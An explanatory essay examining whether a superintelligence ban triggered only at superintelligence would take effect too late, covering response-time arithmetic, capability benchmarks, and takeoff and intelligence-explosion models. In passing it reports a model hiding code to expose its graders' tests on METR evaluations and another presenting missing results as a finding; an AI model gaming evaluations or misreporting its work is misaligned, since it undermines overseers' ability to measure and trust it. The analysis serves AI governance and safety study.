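# Whether a ban triggered at superintelligence would take effect too late

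## What a superintelligence ban says and what "too late" means

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would far outperform humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to persuasion and military strategy. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners have asked governments to ban it. One objection is that a law that waits for superintelligence to appear might take effect after the important steps have already been taken, because AI becomes more capable by degrees and AI systems may come to do much of the work of improving their successors.

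The best-known demand for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025, and the institute has since counted more than 130,000 signatures. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

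Both conditions concern the end of the prohibition. The text does not define when it begins, and contains no test for recognising a superintelligence, no authority to apply such a test, no penalty and no date. The institute describes superintelligence only in a paragraph of context, outside the operative sentence, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks". The difference hardly matters in an open letter, but in a statute it could shift the start of the ban by years, since an AI system may well overtake people at most tasks long before it overtakes them at nearly all.

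In a March 2023 letter, the same institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. Two months later, the heads of several AI companies joined researchers in a one-sentence declaration that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask for any particular law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and signed the 2025 Statement, places it between the two in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He considers it more prescriptive than a declaration of priorities, but not a call to stop building ordinary AI.

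### How developers make a frontier model

Any ban has to take effect at some point in the process by which companies produce frontier models, their most capable general-purpose systems. The process starts with thousands of specialised chips in data centres with a large power supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the price of just 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. The developer uses these chips for the main training run, which can last for months. During the run, software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Engineers measure the size of the run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The resulting weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run and modify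 the model.

In post-training, which follows the main run, the developer trains the model further on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers, and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. This can add abilities that the model did not show before. Staff then test the model and begin to use it inside the company, often well before any customer sees it. This stage is known as internal deployment. Staff use the model partly to write code and run experiments for the next one. Finally, the developer releases the model, either as an online service, which lets the developer keep control of the weights, or as a download that nobody can recall.

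Research on better algorithms continues throughout this sequence and reduces the computation needed for a given level of ability.

### The objection and its timing condition

A prohibition's trigger is the fact that makes it apply, and an endpoint ban is a prohibition triggered by superintelligence. The objection that such a ban would take effect too late rests on three premises. The first is that the ban has no force until superintelligence is reached. The second is that systems developed before then will be dangerous in their own right or will greatly shorten the remaining development. The third is that authorities need time to respond after the ban is triggered.

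*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 essay, makes a similar argument against bans that define the forbidden system as whatever could lead to human extinction. It argues that such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done, when nobody is left to enforce it. That is close to a matter of logic for a ban defined by extinction, but the argument is weaker for one defined by superintelligence, because some time would pass between the arrival of a superintelligence and any harm it might do. The objection then depends on how long that interval is and what anyone could accomplish in it.

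Advocates of a ban largely accept the second premise. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants superintelligence development halted worldwide. They expect that human-level AI (AGI), able to do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person, would probably come before superintelligence. If such systems could take over AI research, they write, the resulting feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Their draft treaty would therefore stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Aguirre (2025), who heads the institute behind the Statement, goes as far in *Keep the Future Human*, whose full title refers to closing the gates to AGI as well as superintelligence.

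Britain is a small example of the third premise. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the Statement, points out in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that the country's AI Security Institute evaluates companies' models only if the companies agree. A government in that position may not learn that a developer has passed a trigger until the developer chooses to tell it.

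"Too late" can have a fairly exact meaning. Let the point of no return be the moment after which a prohibition can no longer prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. A ban that relies on authorities reacting to a trigger then works only if

*time from trigger to point of no return > detection time + decision time + enforcement time.*

The right-hand side is the response time. Detection means finding out that a developer has met the trigger. Decision means agreeing that it has and choosing what to do, which may involve courts, cabinets or several governments. Enforcement means making the developer stop.

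A hypothetical example illustrates the condition, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not as forecasts. Suppose the window between human-level AI and superintelligence is six months, and the point of no return comes when superintelligence arrives. Suppose also that authorities need two months to detect, three to decide and four to enforce, for a total of nine.

| Trigger | Time left at the trigger | Response time | Outcome |
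|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence itself | 0 months | 9 months | 9 months too late |
| Human-level AI | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months too late |
| A precursor capability that appears 5 months before human-level AI | 11 months | 9 months | 2 months to spare |

A precursor capability is an ability short of superintelligence that makes superintelligence quicker to build or harder to stop. In this example, only a ban triggered by a precursor capability takes effect early enough. Even a ban on human-level AI, which many people would consider drastic, takes effect three months too late.

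A faster response could also help. If companies had to report test results at once, detection might take one month, and if the legislature had settled the consequences in advance, the decision might take no time. The response time would fall to five months, and the ban on human-level AI would work with a month to spare. The endpoint ban would still fail if the point of no return coincided with the arrival of superintelligence, because any response takes time. It could succeed only if the point of no return came later, for example because the developer kept the new system securely contained for ten months. The point of no return could just as easily come earlier. If the weights of a model slightly below the trigger spread around the world four months before superintelligence arrived, and the harm became unpreventable at that moment, the precursor trigger would leave seven months instead of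 eleven and would also fail.

The condition leaves out deterrence. A law influences people before anyone breaks it, and a company that intends to obey does not have to be caught. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, expects a serious domestic ban to be a very significant deterrent (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). The lawyer's essay is less hopeful. It compares AI developers to multinationals that practise tax avoidance right up to the line of evasion, especially where the penalty is a fine that they can treat as a cost of business. Deterrence also requires that developers can tell beforehand when they are about to break the ban. An honest company could train a superintelligence by surprise, and so break an endpoint ban without deciding to.

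### A prohibition on development

Supporters of the Statement can reply that the objection misdescribes their proposal, which is a prohibition on *development*. Unlike a ban on possession, it would cover the work that leads to superintelligence, so a developer could break it without ever succeeding. Carlsmith notes that governments already outlaw some kinds of research, including work on chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz interprets the Statement as ruling out any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence coming into being". On that reading, the ban would apply to actions that risk creating superintelligence, before any superintelligence exists.

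The second half of the reply is that the Statement sets an aim for lawmakers to translate into law, so it should not be expected to specify a trigger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed it, concedes that it is not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remains. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compares it to the demand to ban child labour, which people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The signatories do not agree on what sort of measure they have endorsed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it in the press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. In a debate that Liron Shapira hosted, Tegmark spoke of companies having to show an "FDA for AI" (after the American agency that approves medicines) that they meet certain standards. Browne wants a prohibition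 on British soil first and a coalition of states afterwards.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst whose criticism Mowshowitz reports, thinks this vagueness hides the real drawbacks of a ban. He argues that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global body with enormous power, and he does not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Mowshowitz answers that people may establish that they oppose something before they settle how to prevent it, which seems right as a defence of signing. Work on turning the aim into law has also begun. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), lists a British bill, the legislation that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced in the United States, and a draft from his own organisation, ControlAI. But the objection about timing applies to whatever law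 results, rather than to signing, because legislators who adopt the aim still have to choose a trigger.

Carlsmith doubts that a single pause is the right picture and prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of AI development, with approval required before each next step. Within one country, a company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the step is safe, to a government regulator that takes no part in the race, and would wait for the answer. Developers who comply would pause while the regulator decides, so the full response time, including detection and decision, would matter only against those who cheat. The Statement is somewhat similar, since its default is "no" until the two conditions hold, but it requires approval only before the last step, so somebody has to know that the next step is the last. The arrangement is harder between rival states. Carlsmith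 expects each government to fear that foreign evaluators would pass on the technical secrets in its safety cases.

With or without prior approval, a ban on development has to specify which acts count as development. The stages of making a model don't settle this, because the chips, main training run and post-training that might one day produce a superintelligence look much like those that produce an ordinary commercial product. A law could define development by its purpose, but the companies already say their purpose is to build superintelligence, so the law would cover much of what they do today, and they could escape it by no longer saying so. A law could instead define development by its result and forbid a training run if it produced a superintelligence, but then the ban would again be triggered only once a superintelligence existed.

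Mowshowitz tries to find wording between these. "Substantial chance" moves the trigger earlier, but "proximate cause" moves it later, towards the last link in the chain. Suppose a company sets thousands of copies of a human-level model to work on AI research. On a generous reading, the ban already forbids that decision. On a strict reading, the proximate cause is a training run some months later, which the AI systems may themselves have designed, and by then very little of the window is left. To avoid the strict reading, a drafter has to name an earlier, observable trigger, such as an amount of training compute, a capability that a model has shown in tests, or a particular use of models inside the company.

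Algorithmic research is the hardest case. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban should cover it because, if further breakthroughs let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, stopping them might become effectively impossible. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. If that continued while the leading developers stood still, a rogue project with a tenth of their computation would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a halt, because fewer people would be working on the problem with fewer chips, or speed up if AI systems did the research.

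A ban that does not cover this research therefore weakens with every year it lasts. To cover it, governments would have to monitor what researchers think about and try out, both at home and in hostile countries. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed for high confidence "extremely scary". He guesses that a large coalition controlling only computation could keep a ban effective for at least a few years, though probably not for decades.

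## Why continuous progress gives no clear moment for the ban to apply

If legislators choose a capability as the trigger, someone has to measure it. Composite indices of AI ability rise steadily, with no step at which a new kind of system appears, so they give legislators no natural place to draw a line. Scores on individual tests can jump from near zero to near the maximum within months, which leaves little time between the first warning and the crossing of any line drawn there.

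### A steady index and sudden test results

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since then, by 14 points a year. Its earlier estimate, measured from April 2024, was about 15 points a year. Five models in turn held the record between November 2025 and April 2026, and none beat the previous one by much more than three points.

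No point on this scale marks human ability, let alone superintelligence, because both anchors are AI models. Suppose a legislature had nevertheless set the threshold at 160. On the central estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to pass it, in April 2026, with 161.7. But Epoch's 90% interval for that model starts at 159.0, so OpenAI could have argued that it had not passed 160. The interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, reaches 161.2, so a regulator could have argued that this earlier model had already done so. No model released by the end of July had an interval wholly above 160, so the two sides could have disagreed in good faith about the date for nearly five months.

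The scales also change. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put that model, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, at 166. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 169. The difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Astra's score moved further on a competing index, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At launch it scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm then rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives Astra 53, six points ahead of Sol. A statute with a fixed threshold of 60 on that index would have covered Astra at launch but not after the rebuild.

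Scores on individual tests, by contrast, can rise quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% when the benchmark appeared in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% some 14 months later, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 and cut the set from 50 to 43. The corrections also show a risk of writing a benchmark into law. If some of the original answer keys were wrong, no model could have reached a threshold near 100%, however capable it was.

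Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, reported a best score of 0.5% for the models available at its launch in March 2026. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. A regulator watching for a score of 50% would have had about six weeks between the 30% result and the one that passed the threshold.

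Steady progress can produce such jumps by itself. A common formula in educational testing gives the share of problems solved as

*share solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),*

where C is the ability of the person or model, D is the typical difficulty of the problems, and k is larger the more closely the problems resemble each other in difficulty. Take k = 0.4, a value that happens to fit the FrontierMath record. A model eight index points below the difficulty of the test then solves 4% of it, and a model eight points above solves 96%. At 14 points a year, the 16 points between them take about 14 months. The jump and the straight line may therefore be the same progress on two scales. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain in this way. With the same k, its rise would need about a year of ordinary progress, and it took less than half that. Either its puzzles lie unusually close together in difficulty, or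 models improved faster at this kind of task than they did overall.

### One model on both sides of a line

Even on a fixed test with a fixed pass mark, one model can both pass and fail. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second score of 99.9% for Astra from the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains from one step to the next. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had written. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

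The score also depends on how much reasoning the model does. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low. Oddly, it scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low. A legal threshold of 50% would have applied to Astra at three of the six reasoning settings with the Standard harness and at all six with the other harness.

ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies. For a ban on dangerous capabilities, the higher figure seems the better guide, since a hostile user or an ambitious research team would pick the best software available. But then the trigger depends on what other people build later. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia wrote a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's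 score by changing two settings, as it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A developer could release a model below the ban's threshold and find it above the threshold a month later, with the weights unchanged.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had a worse problem with Sol. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, for example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests METR would use to grade it. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them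 gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because METR then had no data left for several of the long tasks.

Suppose a law set its limit at 40 hours, a working week. Sol would be legal under METR's usual scoring and illegal under the other two methods. There is a case for counting the attempts in which it cheated as successes, because a model that can hack its own test has shown a skill that a ban ought to cover. But finding a flaw in a test does not show that a model can finish a project of several weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible way for experts to form an opinion, but a company whose business depended on the result would surely contest it in court.

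### The dispute over whether Astra is human-level AI

With a broader trigger, such as human-level AI, the law would not depend on any one test, but the reaction to Astra suggests that people would disagree about whether a model had met it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on launch day that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote that the evidence was lacking. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, also disputed the claim, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

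People in this dispute accept Astra's scores but disagree about what would qualify it as AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The foundation still does not call Astra AGI because the games in its test, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) points out that the company published no Astra result on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, and that the question therefore remains open even by OpenAI's own standard.

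Newer models have not settled the matter. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he uses a narrower definition of AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer, and concludes that Fable "almost" meets it. Fable produced an economics paper that he thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

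A ban would also change developers' incentives. At present, a developer that claims to have built human-level AI attracts customers and investors. If the same claim halted its work, the developer would have reason to argue that its system fell short of human level, and could cite skeptics such as Gary Marcus.

### Uneven ability

AI systems can be far above people at one task and well below them at a neighbouring one, a pattern Mollick calls "jagged". This is a difficulty for any definition of superintelligence that counts the domains in which AI outperforms people. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra wins 98% of its runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%.

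Ordinary office work shows the gap more clearly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six leading models did on tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues consider that a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying. Results on paid freelance projects are similar. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share that an AI completed to a professional standard rose rapidly, but only from 2.5% to 15.8%.

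The November models are still uneven, and a model can apparently be dangerous in cybersecurity before it can be trusted with simple work such as a bar chart. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither model met Epoch's standard for employees, though they led its capability index. Yet OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy. It is also the company's first publicly released model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

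A ban that waits until AI surpasses people in "most" or "essentially all" domains may start long after the abilities that prompted it have arrived. The Sanders bill partly accounts for this. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* summarises the prohibition as covering AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions "or that could threaten humanity". The second condition would cover a narrow but dangerous system, though officials would have to decide what counts as a threat.

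Unevenness is not always a reason for an earlier date. Several weaknesses that Hong and colleagues found, such as poor experimental design and misread results, would also hamper a system trying to do AI research without supervision. If those weaknesses persist, recursive self-improvement may come later than expected from the mathematics scores. The same delay may not apply to breaking into computers, which requires a narrower range of skills.

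### Whether an arbitrary line can still work

Probably no single index point turns an ordinary AI system into a superintelligence, just as no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. According to the objection from continuity, every line is therefore arbitrary and a ban has no proper moment to begin. That conclusion does not follow, because ages of majority and speed limits are useful even though nobody acquires sound judgement overnight on an eighteenth birthday and driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49.

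They are useful because people can tell which side of the line they are on. A birth certificate settles a person's age, and a driver can read the speedometer before breaking the limit. Legislators also leave a margin, since they set the limit well below the speed at which most drivers would lose control. Capability scores offer no such certainty at present, as Sol's three time horizons show, and a developer often learns the score only after training. A margin, however, is a matter of choice. For a capability index it would have to be at least

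*margin = rate of progress × response time + measurement error.*

At 14 points a year, progress would add 10.5 points during the nine-month response time from the earlier hypothetical example. Adding three points for error gives a margin of 13.5 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released ten months later. If progress were twice as fast, the margin would have to be 24 points.

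It is hard to set a limit with a safety margin because nobody knows what capability score a superintelligence would have, or at what score a system would escape control. Legislators could instead forbid anything more capable than the best system that existed on a given date. That limit would be as arbitrary as any other, but it would not depend on a forecast. They could also limit something inspectors can measure before training ends, such as training compute, though compute is less closely tied to the danger than capability is.

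## How long the window between human-level AI and superintelligence might be

A margin based on 14 points a year would be too small if progress sped up once AI systems did most of the research. Researchers disagree about how much it would speed up. Their estimates of the window between human-level AI and superintelligence range from less than a day to several decades, but are hard to compare because researchers choose different events as its start and end.

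### What the published estimates measure

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far surpassing every human at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines", since designing machines is one of those activities. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But such a machine is already superintelligent by most definitions, so his argument supports a short window only if a human-level system could start the same process.

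In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the takeoff to superintelligence from human-level AI. He called it fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He described its speed as the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", published a year earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how that resistance changes as a mind improves. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and yet produced science and industry, which suggests that natural selection did not run into steeply diminishing returns. However, evolution is a weak guide to how quickly a company with a fixed stock of chips could improve an AI, and Yudkowsky's argument does not show how long the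 window would be.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measured takeoff by its effect on the economy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and puts the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three. At 3% annual growth, output takes more than 20 years to double, so governments could hardly overlook a four-year doubling. But Christiano did not define takeoff in terms of human-level AI or superintelligence, so a takeoff that is slow in his sense could still include a window of a few months between the two, although that window would come after years of visible economic upheaval.

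Tom Davidson modelled the automation of work in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point when it could do all of them. He also gives figures for AI research alone, where takeoff is slower. He expects AI to automate AI research first, so more than 20% of that research would already be automated by the time AI could readily do 20% of tasks across the economy.

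Both of the periods Davidson estimates end at about human-level AI. They measure how much warning people would have before that point, though many readers take them for estimates of what happens afterwards. His model implies that the window between human-level AI and superintelligence is much shorter. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he predicts significantly superhuman AI within a year of AI that can do every human job.

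*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, starts from an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought the same year, Daniel Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that could handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. They argued that the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the size of the effect. Their end point is an amount of progress, measured in years at the old pace, which they do not claim is superintelligence.

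| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes to days (fast), months to years (moderate), decades or centuries (slow) |
| Christiano | Start of a four-year doubling of world output | First one-year doubling | About a two-in-three chance that the four-year doubling finishes first |
| Davidson, whole economy | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3, 80% under 10 |
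| Davidson, AI research only | AI can do 20% of AI research | AI can do 100% | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3, 70% under 10 |
| Davidson's model, in Astral Codex Ten's summary | AI can do all human jobs | Significantly superhuman AI | Within 1 year |
| *AI 2027* | AI outperforms the best programmers | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research | More than 3 years' worth of progress | About 60% within 1 year |

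Davidson and Houlden estimate only about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth of AI progress would happen within a year. In comments on their paper, one of them conceded that its figures for how far software can improve were "especially speculative" and that a wider range would raise the estimated chance of a dramatic intelligence explosion.

### How the feedback works

Most recent estimates rest on a simple model with one crucial number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. If r is 2, capability doubles twice each time research doubles, while if r is 0.5, research must double twice for capability to double once.

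To double capability once, researchers must increase the total of past research by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it, because the easier ideas have gone. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that its output grows in proportion to its capability. After each doubling, the AI workforce gets through twice as much research in a month. The time for the next doubling is the extra work divided by the extra output:

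*next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1).*

At r = 2, for example, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. At r = 1, the research needed doubles along with the workforce, and the pace stays constant. Below 1, the research needed grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows even though machines do all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

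| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 months | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 4 months | 43 months | 13 years |

Ten doublings multiply capability about a thousandfold, but nobody knows whether that is enough for superintelligence. If it took twenty doublings, the total time would grow by little more than a week at r = 2, because the later doublings take almost no time. It would rise to five years at r = 1 and to more than 270 years at r = 0.7. Someone who thinks superintelligence is much further away than its builders suppose therefore has good reason to expect a long window if r is 1 or less, but hardly any if r is 2.

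The totals in the table also depend on how long the first doubling takes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. A first doubling of three months therefore assumes that AI has already made software research two and a half times as fast. Without that speedup, all the totals would be two and a half times as long, and ten doublings at r = 2 would take just over two years.

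In many of these models, a doubling of "capability" means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. A thousand times as many human-level researchers would not themselves be a superintelligence, though they might build one.

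Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough way to convert algorithmic efficiency into general ability. Across past models, each doubling of training compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same. Ten doublings of efficiency would then add about 45 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, which includes the effect of ever larger training runs, a 45-point gain would take a little over three years.

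### How well anyone knows r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues put both at a factor of three a year, which gives an r of about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down. They call this calibration very rough. They also list other estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, ranging from 2.5-fold a year for the main training run of large models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. With the same growth in research effort, the lower estimate gives r = 0.8, and ten doublings would take about five years. The higher estimate gives r = 2.1, and they would take less than ten months.

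Davidson and Houlden allowed for even more uncertainty, letting r vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. In the simple model, the window is more than 4,000 years when r is 0.4 and less than eight months when r is 3.6. A window of thousands of years only means that the feedback dies out and progress depends on other things, such as more chips.

The data come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Even a precise estimate of r from that period might not apply to AI researchers, which can work in much larger numbers but may be worse at choosing what to work on. Research effort is also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a sign that total research effort is now growing much faster than they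 assumed. If algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, r is now below 1.

r also may not stay constant. If the software that runs a model on its chips already works at 50% of the theoretical maximum, engineers can double its efficiency only once. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of the work where results are easy to check, so they expect "growth spurts" that end when the remaining parts limit overall progress. A spurt could still matter for a ban. If r stayed at 2 for the first five doublings and the feedback then stopped, software would still have improved 32-fold in eight and a half months.

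### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, each researcher would have a hundredth of the computing power. Careful thought might make up for this, because good researchers can learn a lot from a small experiment, unless the important effects appear only in models close to the largest size.

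*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, that suggests substitution is easy. The paper expresses the result as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power and a software explosion is possible. If it is below 1, the scarcity eventually holds research back, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case human researchers alone could set one off.

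Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both estimates come from the same data. Computing power became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

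So the paper supports either side of the argument, depending on which kind of experiment matters, a question it leaves open. Its estimates use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Lacking figures for research computing power, the paper assumes that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. A different constant ratio would not change the result, but the paper warns that a ratio that shifted over the decade could badly distort the second estimate. Epoch has since estimated that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with one third.

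Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to deliver their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm adds nothing until the company has enough chips to exploit it, and automated research with a fixed stock of chips would soon stall. But they also mention another possible explanation, which is that researchers found algorithms suited to ever larger runs because they knew such runs were coming. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different algorithms.

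### Waiting times and human work

In the simple model, the tenth doubling at r = 2 takes four days. Taken literally, the model fits infinitely many doublings into less than eleven months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He points to the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Otherwise progress may still be faster than exponential, but each improvement has to wait for the previous one.

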